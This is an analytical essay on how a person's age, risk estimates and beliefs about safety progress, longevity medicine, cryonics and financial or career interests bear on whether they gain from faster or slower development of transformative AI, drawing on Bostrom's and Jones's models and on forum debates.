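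This argument depends on who is worse off, which is hard to settle when people differ in age. The old are worse off if the measure is how many years a person has left, but the young are if it is how many years a person has already lived. Doubling the 25-year-old's weight on this second measure lengthens the wait in the example to five years. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition, which will kill them both at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let the one who gets it live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years.

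He finds total lifespan a more plausible measure. If recent gains in life expectancy continue, he thinks people now aged about 80 in rich countries may end up with the shortest total lives, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. On this measure too, the young would get less weight and the best launch date would move closer. But this result depends on the projected progress. At 2024 death rates, an American of 25 can expect to reach 80, while one of 75 can expect to reach 87, having already survived the risks of earlier ages. If medical progress were slow enough, the young would have the shorter lives, and the priority argument would favour waiting.

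Another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", would lengthen the timeline considerably. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. A 75-year-old would have almost nothing to gain from extra years, while a launch that killed a 25-year-old would deprive that person of most of what matters. Bostrom suspects that people find this view attractive because old age today so often brings pain, loneliness and failing health, which successful AI is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up no more than one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to keep the time. The study is good evidence that many people over 70 still want to live, but because it only covered trade-offs within a single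 year, it is weak evidence of how much anyone would value another century after living for several.

Bostrom raises the possibility that the people who control deployment will always be neither very old nor very sick, and will gain from waiting a few decades. When those decades have passed, a similar group may have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent such endless postponement in most cases, but worries about it more if a single company or an international body decides alone.

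### When AI would arrive anyway

An optimal delay is measured from today, but nobody can launch transformative AI today. Whether a person gains from faster or slower development therefore depends on how their best launch date compares with the date they otherwise expect. In the worked case, the best date for a man of 30 is about 2044. He would gain from slowing development if he expects AI in 2028, and from speeding it up a little if he expects it in 2050.

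Forecasts differ by decades, so the table below covers an early date and a late one. It uses Arias and colleagues' death rates for men and women combined. The last two columns assume that a launch on the expected date has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They show the highest risk a person could accept to have the launch two years earlier and still expect as many years of life.

| Age in 2026 | Chance of being alive in 2028 | Chance of being alive in 2050 | Acceptable risk for a launch two years before 2028 | Acceptable risk for a launch two years before 2050 |
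|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.7% | 94% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 77% | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| 75 | 94% | 4% | 10% | 50% |

A 50-year-old who expects AI in 2028 is nearly certain to live that long, so getting it two years earlier would improve her own prospects only if the speed-up raised the risk from AI by less than about half a percentage point. If she expects it in 2050, she has almost a one in four chance of dying first, and the same speed-up would improve her prospects if it raised the risk by less than four points.

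The 75-year-old can accept a 50 per cent risk because she has so little chance of benefiting, not because she has a very strong interest in speed. Moving the launch from 2050 to 2048 would raise her chance of being alive for it from about 4 per cent to 8, so she would probably miss it either way. AI would have to arrive decades earlier to make much difference to her.

Knight Lee, commenting on the LessWrong post *winning the power to lose*, wrote that people used to have a good selfish argument for wanting the singularity before they die of old age, but that shorter timelines have made it much weaker. That is right for people who are young or middle-aged, but less true for the very old. A 75-year-old has about a 6 per cent chance of dying within two years, so even a launch in 2028 could come too late for her.

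For younger people who expect AGI soon, its launch may be the greatest threat to their lives. One pseudonymous forum author estimated that most people in their twenties or thirties had about a 10 per cent chance of dying before AGI, and that the author's own chance of being killed by unsafe AGI was 35 per cent. If estimates like these are right, safety work would protect the author much better than faster development would.

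Each survival figure in the table is for a single arrival date, but a careful forecast spreads probability over many dates. A 50-year-old whose median is 2050 thinks AI is as likely to come after that year as before it. If much of the later half of her forecast falls well after 2050, her chance of living to see AI could be lower than the 77 per cent in the table. Two people with the same median may also have different interests if only one of them thinks a much later date is possible.

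### A selfish 50-year-old and a 50 per cent risk

One forum commenter claimed that simple arithmetic should make any selfish person strongly support acceleration towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), even at a high p(doom). The commenter gave the example of a selfish person over 50 who puts the risk at about 50 per cent. The commenter argued that this person will probably die within about forty years without acceleration, but has an even chance of an endless, happy life with it.

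Another participant, who also mentioned cryonics, answered that this doesn't follow for anyone who thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years and ASI a year or two later. On that timeline, going even faster would mostly add to the danger and do little for personal survival. The first commenter agreed that the argument depends on when ASI would arrive without a push to go faster, and on how much the push would raise the risk. But the commenter guessed that plenty of people expect ASI later than that, and added that the world certainly isn't behaving as though ASI were only three to seven years away. A third person told 50-year-olds that they would be alive for ASI anyway, and might as well enjoy their fifties and take the risk when they had less to lose.

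The original claim is correct if the only alternative is never launching, as in the go/no-go model, or if a safe launch is far enough in the future. For an American man of 50, launching today at 50 per cent risk would be better than a perfectly safe launch more than about 33 years from now, because he would probably not live to see the safe one.

The commenter's conclusion fails if he can choose a shorter wait that makes the launch even slightly safer. At 50, his chance of dying in the next year is about half a per cent, and in half of those cases the launch would have killed him anyway. Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 50 per cent to about 49.8. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, his best wait is 14 years, which is close to the advice about enjoying his fifties. His conclusion holds only if waiting adds almost no safety or the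 only available delay is very long.

People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no forecast can resolve. Adam Kaufman, in another comment on *winning the power to lose*, pointed out that some people would happily take a 50 per cent chance of death in exchange for a 50 per cent chance of aligned ASI, while others wouldn't risk a 10 per cent chance of extinction for a 90 per cent chance of utopia. The calculations above assume that a person wants the highest average number of years of life. They leave out the interest in waiting of somebody who would refuse to stake their remaining thirty years on a coin toss, whatever the prize.

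### A 4.3 per cent chance of dying before 45

Another dispute was about the people who should have the least reason to want AI soon. An opponent of pausing AI considered a ten-year pause that would cut the chance of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1. About 68 million people would die each year, or 680 million over the decade, which is 8.3 per cent of the world's population. If AI-assisted medicine could have saved them, the pause would raise an average person's risk of death by far more than the one percentage point it took off the risk of catastrophe.

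The person on the other side was in their mid-twenties and replied that they were very unlikely to die of natural causes in the next twenty years. Given how dangerous they thought AI was, slowing it down was strongly in their self-interest. They would feel quite differently if they expected to die of old age within five years.

The opponent of a pause then found from 2019 figures that a typical American man of 25 had a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before 45, and thought this comparable to the chance of being killed by AI over the same period. Life would also become much better if AI went well. So a pause didn't seem worth it to the opponent even if the young person considered only their own interests, and the young person presumably had older relatives to think of.

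The 4.3 per cent figure is still about right. Arias and colleagues' table for 2024 gives 4.4 per cent, and the Social Security Administration's table for 2022 gives 5.4 per cent. The young person admitted that the figure was higher than they had thought, but suspected that many of those deaths came from existing illnesses they didn't have, or from accidents that AI might only partly prevent. They later asked an AI research tool about their own case, and it estimated 1.5 to 3 per cent. They also put their chance of being killed by AI within twenty years above 4 per cent, but acknowledged that this was controversial.

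Even if both dangers were exactly 4.3 per cent, whether to wait would depend on how much of the AI risk the wait would remove. An American man of 25 who faced a 4.3 per cent risk from a launch today would gain from waiting twenty years if the risk fell below about 1.3 per cent by then. If the risk fell by 10 per cent a year, it would be about 0.5 per cent after twenty years, and his best wait would be between ten and eleven years. If twenty years of work only halved the risk, he would do better to launch at once. Given a choice between a 2 per cent risk in two years and a 1 per cent risk after a twenty-year pause, the young person could "kind of see" the selfish case for not pausing, though they still cared about humanity's survival.

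The result of the opponent's first calculation also changes when it uses the young person's own death rate. An average American man of 25 has a 1.7 per cent chance of dying over ten years, compared with the 8.3 per cent used for the average person. Launching now at 2 per cent risk and launching in ten years at 1 per cent risk both give him about 1,372 expected years, so the pause that looked disastrous for the average person makes no difference to him. For a man of 75, the pause would cut expected life from 1,372 years to about 807.

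### Directions by date and danger

The last table compares the best launch date for American men aged 30, 50 and 75 with expected launch dates of 2028 and 2050, at four levels of danger. In every case the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, so a launch with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe today would have a 4 per cent chance in 2050. "Sooner" means that a man's best date is before the expected date, and "later" means that it is after.

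| Catastrophe probability for a launch today | Launch expected in 2028 | Launch expected in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Sooner at 50 and 75, slightly later at 30 | Sooner at all three ages |
| 20% | Sooner at 75, later at 30 and 50 | Sooner at all three ages |
| 50% | Later at all three ages | Sooner at 50 and 75, about right at 30 |
| 95% | Later at all three ages | Sooner at 50 and 75, later at 30 |

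## How assumptions about safety and the benefits change the answer

A person's best launch date also depends on how dangerous AI is, how quickly research is making it safer, and what it would do for them. The comparisons below change one assumption at a time for a person with 40 expected years of ordinary life. They start from the worked case, in which a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, success brings 1,400 years of life, and the best wait is eight months. That case assumes a constant death rate, which makes the calculated wait too short for most real people, so the comparisons are more reliable than the dates.

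### Starting risk and safety progress

Bostrom's formula gives these optimal delays for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
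| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A higher starting risk never shortens the wait. Safety progress has a less obvious effect, because both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch.

If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, waiting a year lowers it from 20 per cent to 19.8. This adds about 2.8 expected years of life, and the person also lives roughly one more ordinary year. But the 2.5 per cent chance of dying during the wait takes away 28 expected years, so waiting is not worthwhile. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, waiting the first year is clearly worthwhile, but after about fifteen months the risk is down to 1 per cent and waiting longer gains little. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is longest, at 3.3 years, when research removes about 24 per cent of the risk each year.

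Someone who has given up on safety research and someone who expects it to succeed quickly may therefore both want AI soon. But the first launches at 20 per cent risk and can expect 1,120 years of life, while the second launches at 1 per cent risk and can expect about 1,340.

If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk a year, a person thinking only of their own survival gains from delay only when the starting risk is above 69 per cent. A pessimist who thinks researchers are making no progress and puts the starting risk at 40 per cent must therefore have another reason for wanting a long pause, such as concern for future generations or a belief that the pause would itself speed up safety research.

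### What a successful launch is worth

The next table uses the same risk and rate of safety progress as the worked case but varies what the person expects to gain or lose.

| Changed assumption | Optimal delay | Catastrophe probability at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Success adds 20 years of life | 10.8 years | 6.4% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 15.1% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6 months | 18.9% |
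| Twice as good, with a 3% discount rate | None | 20% |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| Catastrophe is as bad as success is good | 7.3 years | 9.3% |

If success adds only 20 years, the person is comparing 60 years of life with 40. A year of ordinary life matters more here than when success meant 1,400 years, because it is a sixtieth of the total. At the start, waiting a year gains about 1.3 expected years from the lower risk and one from the ordinary year, and loses only 1.2. Launching immediately would still be better than never launching, since the 20 per cent risk is below the 33 per cent limit for that choice.

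The wait falls from 5.2 years if success brings a total of 100 years of life to 2.5 years if it brings 200. People who expect AI to cure cancer but not ageing may therefore have a very different interest from people who expect it to cure both, though it hardly matters whether a cure for ageing brings 500 years of life or 5,000.

The discount rate, ρ, stands here for impatience alone, because the model counts the risk of dying separately. The optimal delay becomes

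t* = (1/r)·ln[p0(m0 + ρ + r)/(m0 − m1)].

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, this comes to 2.6 years. Discounting shrinks the value of 1,400 years of life to about 33 years, and the value of the ordinary 40 years to about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, so taking a risk to get it is less attractive. If the only alternative were never launching, the highest acceptable risk would drop from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

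Some delays in Bostrom's discounted table are so long that they amount to a refusal. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 142 years, and this person would have about a 3 per cent chance of living that long.

Discounting can favour an earlier launch instead of a later one if life after the launch is better as well as longer. Each year of waiting is then a year of worse life, which matters more to an impatient person than losing a distant century. Bostrom's formulas imply that this reversal happens when life after the launch is more than 1 + (m0 − m1)/r times as good as life now, which is only 1.23 times in the worked case. If safety progress were 1 per cent a year, life after the launch would have to be 3.4 times as good.

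Even if life after launch were infinitely good, it could still be worth waiting for the risk to fall. At a 3 per cent discount rate, someone facing an initial risk of 50 per cent would wait 3.6 years, because waiting improves their chance of getting that life.

The calculations so far count each extra year as much as the last, apart from discounting. But hardly anyone would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the average number of years is the same as if they declined. Bostrom represents this reluctance with the function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life ahead and a higher γ means that extra years lose value faster. He takes γ = 0.26 from work in health economics. If we apply the function to undiscounted years, a person with 40 years left would accept the coin toss only if winning left them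 with at least about 102 years.

This change lengthens the wait only from zero to 1.1 years, but γ is uncertain for lives this long. The estimates come from research on ordinary lifespans, so applying them to lives of many centuries is a guess. A person who thought a third century would add almost nothing to their life would have interests closer to those of someone who gains 20 years from success.

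One reader of Bostrom's forum post objected that the models leave out outcomes worse than death, fearing that powerful people might align AI with their own wishes and use it to dominate everyone else for ever. Another replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines were better at everything, but conceded that this wouldn't prevent sadism. The last row of the table shows an extreme case, in which the whole 20 per cent risk is of outcomes as bad as 1,400 good years are good. That halves the risk at which it is best to stop waiting and extends the wait to 7.3 years. Few people would put all the danger in that category, but even a modest share lengthens the wait somewhat.

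### More wealth or more years

AI might make people much richer without making them live much longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), Jones uses two models to work out how much extinction risk that would justify.

In the first model, a society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending the world. (Jones made up the risk figures to show how the model works.) Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as

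g > δ·v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly extinction risk, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. At first the AI is worth running, because 10 per cent is more than 6 times 1 per cent. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra consumption less. They should stop when v reaches 10.

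How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones also tries two functions that put a ceiling on well-being. With the milder one, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not start at all in either case.

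The second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment of adoption, and allows AI to lower death rates too. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people die at a rate of 1 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. A successful AI may halve the death rate and raise life expectancy to 200. These are the highest extinction risks worth accepting:

| What AI does | Milder ceiling on well-being | Stronger ceiling |
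|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

In the model, even infinite consumption makes people only slightly more willing to accept extinction risk, because the wellbeing they get from consumption has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer life has no such limit. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying from an individual's standpoint. With his discount rate of 1 per cent, halving the death rate raises the value of a life from 50 discounted years to about 67, which justifies a 25 per cent extinction risk even if no one becomes richer.

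A comfortable person who expects AI to bring only growth therefore has little selfish reason to accept much danger. Poor people have more reason to, because extra consumption matters more to them. But Jones's result depends on extra years of life not losing value as they add up, the way extra consumption does. For somebody who cares little about living past 100, the second row of the table would look more like the first.

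Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. If AI's only benefit is infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent (using the milder ceiling), because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. The 91 per cent figure assumes a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added the possibility of such a delay to the model, and in August 2025 reported a coding error in the results. With the corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases.

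### Other ways to live longer

Waiting is so harmful in these models because only AI can lower a person's death rate. If anti-ageing medicine developed without advanced AI halved this person's death rate, the optimal delay in the worked case would rise from eight months to 6.6 years. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to launch AGI in 50 years' time, because a 50-year wait would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

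Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A reader complained under his post that he had modelled safety progress in great detail but treated the main alternative way of saving lives as a side calculation. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine had made slow technical progress so far and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to matter globally. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he counted as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

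Leaving out the chance of a medical breakthrough biases the main results towards haste, by an amount that depends on how likely the breakthrough is. A one-in-five chance that medicine immediately halves the death rate would lengthen the optimal wait from eight months to about a year and a half, and an even chance would lengthen it to about three years. Assuming an immediate effect is generous, given how long clinical trials take. A small chance of a breakthrough therefore changes the best date somewhat, but a wait of decades becomes attractive only if there is a good chance of a large breakthrough.

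Cryonics, a different kind of substitute, preserves a person's body or brain at very low temperature after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Someone who dies before the launch still has a chance of benefiting from it. The optimal delay in the worked case is about a year and a half if that chance is 10 per cent, and 7.4 years if it is 50 per cent.

Another of Bostrom's readers thought that if superintelligence could probably recover preserved minds, it would be absurd to launch immediately at a 50 per cent risk that research lowers by 1 per cent a year. The arithmetic supports this when the chance of recovery is about one in two or better. The best wait is then centuries long, and the person would almost certainly spend most of it frozen. Somebody would also have to keep the freezers running all that time. A third reader noticed that the argument for gambling on AI works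 at least as well for cryonics, which offers a small chance of a very long life and doesn't risk killing anyone else.

Bostrom accepted that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best timeline for people now alive. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, and perhaps have for decades, but hardly anyone signs up and he thought the social obstacles were formidable. This is a good reason to leave cryonics out of a calculation for the whole population. But it still matters to the self-interest of someone who has signed up and expects it to work, because that person has less to fear from delay than others of the same age.

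### Speed first, then a pause

All these delays are based on the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate until the launch. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. The first phase of his model lasts until AGI becomes technically possible, and the second is any deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment. During the pause, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the following year, 5 or 10 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent after that. The risk almost halves in the first sixteen months, whereas it would fall by only an eighth at a steady 10 per cent a year.

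Suppose someone puts the risk of a launch today at 50 per cent and expects AGI to become possible in five years, with the risk falling by 10 per cent a year until then. In this model they also discount the future at 3 per cent, expect life after the launch to be twice as good, and value extra years less the more they have. If they can't influence when AGI arrives, their best pause is 1.3 years, so the launch comes 6.3 years from now. If they could choose both dates, they would want AGI immediately, followed by a pause of about four years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Asking whether this person wants faster or slower development makes little sense, because they want fast progress until AGI is possible and then a delay before launch.

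The exact lengths deserve little weight because many of the best pauses in Bostrom's tables last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress would slow down.

The bigger problem is that the person has to support speed before knowing whether the pause will happen. If AGI arrives at once and its developers deploy it without pausing, the risk at launch is 50 per cent, whereas five more years of ordinary research would have lowered it to 30 per cent. The person can then expect 700 undiscounted years of life instead of 875. One of Bostrom's readers called a similar plan "the Tokyo Drift strategy", comparing it to a car that accelerates towards a cliff and pulls the handbrake at the last second.

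Bostrom gives some reasons to doubt that pausing would help. He thinks the leading company can safely pause only until a competitor catches up, and he puts the current lead at a few months. A longer pause would need governments, and he lists many ways that could go wrong, including secret military programmes and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. The pause could itself be dangerous if systems just short of AGI helped people make weapons. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best length for it in one of his high-risk scenarios would drop from 6.3 years to 2.6.

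If a system can be tested for safety, any fixed launch date could be a mistake. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk may be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail the test. In one scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, since developers can launch early when the results are good. In another, it lengthens the pause from 3.9 years to just over five. The best choice here is a rule about what to do after each result, and a person who followed it could switch from wanting speed to wanting delay within a week without any change in their interests.

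### Which beliefs decide the direction

Suppose the person in the worked case expects AI in five years if nobody speeds it up or slows it down. Their best wait is eight months, so they would gain from speed. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, this holds at any rate of steady safety progress, because the best wait is never longer than 3.3 years. It also holds if they discount at 5 per cent a year, or if the prize rises from centuries to millennia.

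With safety progress at 10 per cent a year, this person would instead gain from slower development if they put the starting risk above about 32 per cent. They would also gain from it if they expected success to give them about 100 years of life or less, thought other medicine would soon halve their death rate, or thought they had a 50 per cent chance of being revived after cryonic preservation. If they trusted developers to pause once AGI was possible, they might favour faster development now, even at a risk that would otherwise make them prefer delay.

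People in the AI debate often state their p(doom), but they less often say how many years of life they expect to gain or whether they think a late pause would hold. Someone who knows only a colleague's age and p(doom) may therefore misjudge whether faster or slower AI development is in that colleague's interest.

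## Interests in money, career, standing and family

The calculations so far count extra years of life as all a person stands to gain or lose. Forecasters and campaigners also have salaries, shares, reputations and relatives. Any of these may matter more to them than the chance of living for centuries, and some would lead them to the same opinions as that chance would.

### Shares in AI companies

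Anthropic was valued at $61 billion in July 2025, when Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) profiled its chief executive. About a year later it raised money at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). Ignoring dilution, an employee's stake of one ten-thousandth of the company would have grown from $6.1 million to $96.5 million. In October 2026 Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page carried a report that the company's seven founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly, or nearly $29 billion each.

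Investors pay for expected progress, so a shareholder in an AI company gains if people think AI will soon be very capable and loses if governments stop its development. It would suit shareholders to believe in short timelines and a low probability of catastrophe. But they have less to gain from speed than this suggests, because they can't use the money if they die. As in Jones's models with a ceiling on well-being, wealth alone justifies little risk of extinction, and someone who already has $96 million would gain less than most people from getting richer. A rich shareholder thinking only of their own life therefore has little reason to accept much extra danger for extra money. They may still want to keep their job and feel good about doing it, and believing that catastrophe is unlikely helps with both.

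How long employees keep a financial stake in AI depends partly on when they can sell their shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a stock market listing could let employees sell shares they have earned. Someone who then invested the money outside AI would have a much smaller financial stake in what the public thinks of AI.

People can also gain financially from talk of danger. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, claimed that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. An Nvidia spokesperson spoke of "regulatory capture", in which established firms get rules that protect them from competitors. Amodei told Big Technology that Huang's claim was an outrageous lie. Amodei had called for limits on chip exports to China, which would cost Nvidia sales, so Huang had a financial reason to discredit him. Whatever the truth about Amodei, an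 AI company can gain from a low estimate of p, which keeps regulators away, or from a high one, which may bring in rules that smaller rivals can't meet, so knowing that someone owns shares doesn't tell us which estimate would suit them.

### Salaries for warning about AI

Founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly works to speed up AI, wrote an essay criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments under the essay on an online forum, one reader suspected motivated reasoning. This reader usually disliked such accusations but made an exception for cases they considered extreme, including tobacco companies and accelerationist AI companies. Another reader replied that the same suspicion applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, pays him about $600,000 a year and Soares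 about $235,000, and they would probably lose that income if they announced that extinction was very unlikely.

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its filing for 2024, confirms the pay figures, listing $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares. Salaries this high are recent. Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which compiles such filings, gives $573,477 for 2023 and a total of $2,413,346 over eleven returns, so he averaged about $138,000 in the other nine. Civic Intelligence's *Nate Soares* gives totals that average about $130,000 a year over ten MIRI returns.

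The claim about donors is weaker, at least in the short run. MIRI received $595,907 in contributions in 2024, slightly less than it paid Yudkowsky. It spent $6.5 million, mostly from savings, and ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million, enough for more than two years at that rate. If donors had left in protest, MIRI could have kept paying salaries at first, but it would eventually have needed to raise money again to keep operating.

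Other participants doubted that the salaries gave much reason for bias. One said that a safety researcher at OpenAI starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity, and that MIRI's work would transfer to other risks from AI. Soares used to be an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could presumably go back to industry. Another participant replied that these comparisons only show how well the whole field pays. On this view, both sides have a financial motive to think AI is extremely important, unlike people who work on malaria or factory farming.

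Yudkowsky said that he had received a gift of cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would have enough savings to change his mind freely. He had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. Its first big backer originally funded it to build advanced AI as fast as possible, but in 2001 Yudkowsky told that backer that making AI safe might require separate work. In the early 2020s he declared that this work would not be finished in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the world. He took this as a sign that he could change the mission a third time without losing his job. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so they are weak evidence of what donors would do if he became less worried.

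One of Mechanize's founders agreed that he stood to profit far more from his opinions than Yudkowsky did, but denied that money had shaped them. He had been arguing against a pause since at least 2023, before he planned to start an AI company. He argued that a selfish person could have kept quiet, or founded a company to do the same work and described it as safety-focused. He also thought that people's friends influence them much more than money does. One person's advocacy rarely changes a policy, so holding a view that goes against their financial interests is unlikely to hurt them financially. Many billionaires, for example, call for higher taxes.

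The dates are his best evidence, since a company he had not yet thought of could not have shaped what he wrote in 2023. He already opposed a pause when he helped to found the company, which suggests a selection effect in which his views led him to the work. The dates don't show that he would find it as easy to change his mind now. If advocacy is as cheap as he says, money explains little about MIRI's views either. The reader who first brought up the salaries agreed with this, and had only wanted to show how easily people can make the same accusation against the other side.

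### Taylor's "The AI Timelines Scam"

In her 2019 LessWrong essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor argued that social and financial pressures push AI forecasts towards early dates. A project that promises results soon is easier to fund. Her main example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union provided 1.3 billion euros, though by 2013 many people considered the project a failure.

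Taylor saw another precedent in Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme begun in 1982 to build intelligent machines. It alarmed Americans and then fell far short of its goals. In 1992 the New York Times reported that some American computer scientists accused colleagues of exaggerating the Japanese threat to get more money from the US government. Taylor thought there was something similar in the argument that cautious people had to build AGI first because others would soon build a dangerous version. She was also suspicious of an organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would bring AGI closer.

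Taylor also cited as evidence how researchers treated critics. When Gary Marcus repeated his doubts about deep learning on Twitter in 2018, some told him to offer a solution of his own, and one told him to make his case at scientific conferences instead of in magazines. Taylor objected that anyone who must propose another route to AGI before criticising the current one will end up supporting the idea that AGI is near. She did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying.

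That made her title easy to criticize. One reader objected that "scam" suggests fraud, while her argument was mostly about unconscious bias. The same reader thought she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates, but she denied this. Another reader listed well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who said AGI was far away. Many in the field remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after failed promises, and thought long timelines looked more scientific. A professor whose tweet she had quoted said it lacked context, and she added a note.

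Readers also disagreed about who gains from alarm. One said most people they knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, not businesses. Another answered that nonprofits and universities have even more reason to exaggerate, because the public seeks their advice when a new technology seems both promising and dangerous. Someone also suggested that a cautious forecaster could keep their reasoning secret but publish the forecast and how much of it rested on that reasoning.

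Six years later, one of the commenters wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The boosters of 2019 had been right that people underrated AI, whatever their incentives. This doesn't settle the argument about AGI, because a twenty-year forecast made in 2019 has until 2039 to come true. Taylor's historical cases show that bad forecasts can bring in money. But she chose projects that failed, and without a comparison with projects that promised less, her cases can't show how much the search for funding contributes to early dates in general.

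### Careers and reputations

Short timelines make AI laboratories seem more valuable and safety groups seem more urgent, but only up to a point. Once Yudkowsky decided that safety research would not finish in time, MIRI had a reason to stop running research workshops. A student starting a five-year doctorate in AI safety has a career interest in advanced AI taking more than five years to arrive.

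Forecasters who want to protect their reputations often have a reason to predict later dates. A professor who predicts AGI for 2060 will probably retire before anyone can prove the forecast wrong, while one who predicts it for 2028 may soon look foolish. People well known for their scepticism have a further reason to want slow progress, and people who became known for predicting doom have the opposite incentive.

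Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that people like discussing timelines because they want to have the right answer and because it feels like a game. These motives don't favour any particular date. Someone who has them might forecast more carefully, or might just revise their date whenever their friends do.

### Elmore on equity and the singularity

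In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the podcaster Liron Shapira interviewed Elmore about why so many people in technical AI safety resist a pause. She thinks some of them want the danger to remain a technical problem they can handle in their own way. She also thinks people with equity in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their company will win and perhaps bring about the singularity, a transformation of life by superintelligence. She believes this affects many core people "at some level".

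Her claim combines two interests that would be hard for an outsider to tell apart, since a shareholder who hopes to get rich and one who hopes to live for centuries might both oppose a pause. Someone with neither interest could also have reasons to oppose one. Bostrom worries that a pause could move the work to less scrupulous developers, and that computer hardware might keep improving during it, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended.

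Part of Elmore's case rests on people she doesn't show to own shares. She was shocked that LessWrong's users gave Yudkowsky and Soares's book a cool reception, and concluded that saving the world had never been their real aim. According to Shapira, the site's team replied that LessWrong exists to bring out new ideas and that its readers already knew Yudkowsky's. Elmore also said that his followers had always thought of themselves as futurists and couldn't stand being called Luddites. If she is right, some people were slow to support a pause because of concern for their standing rather than money.

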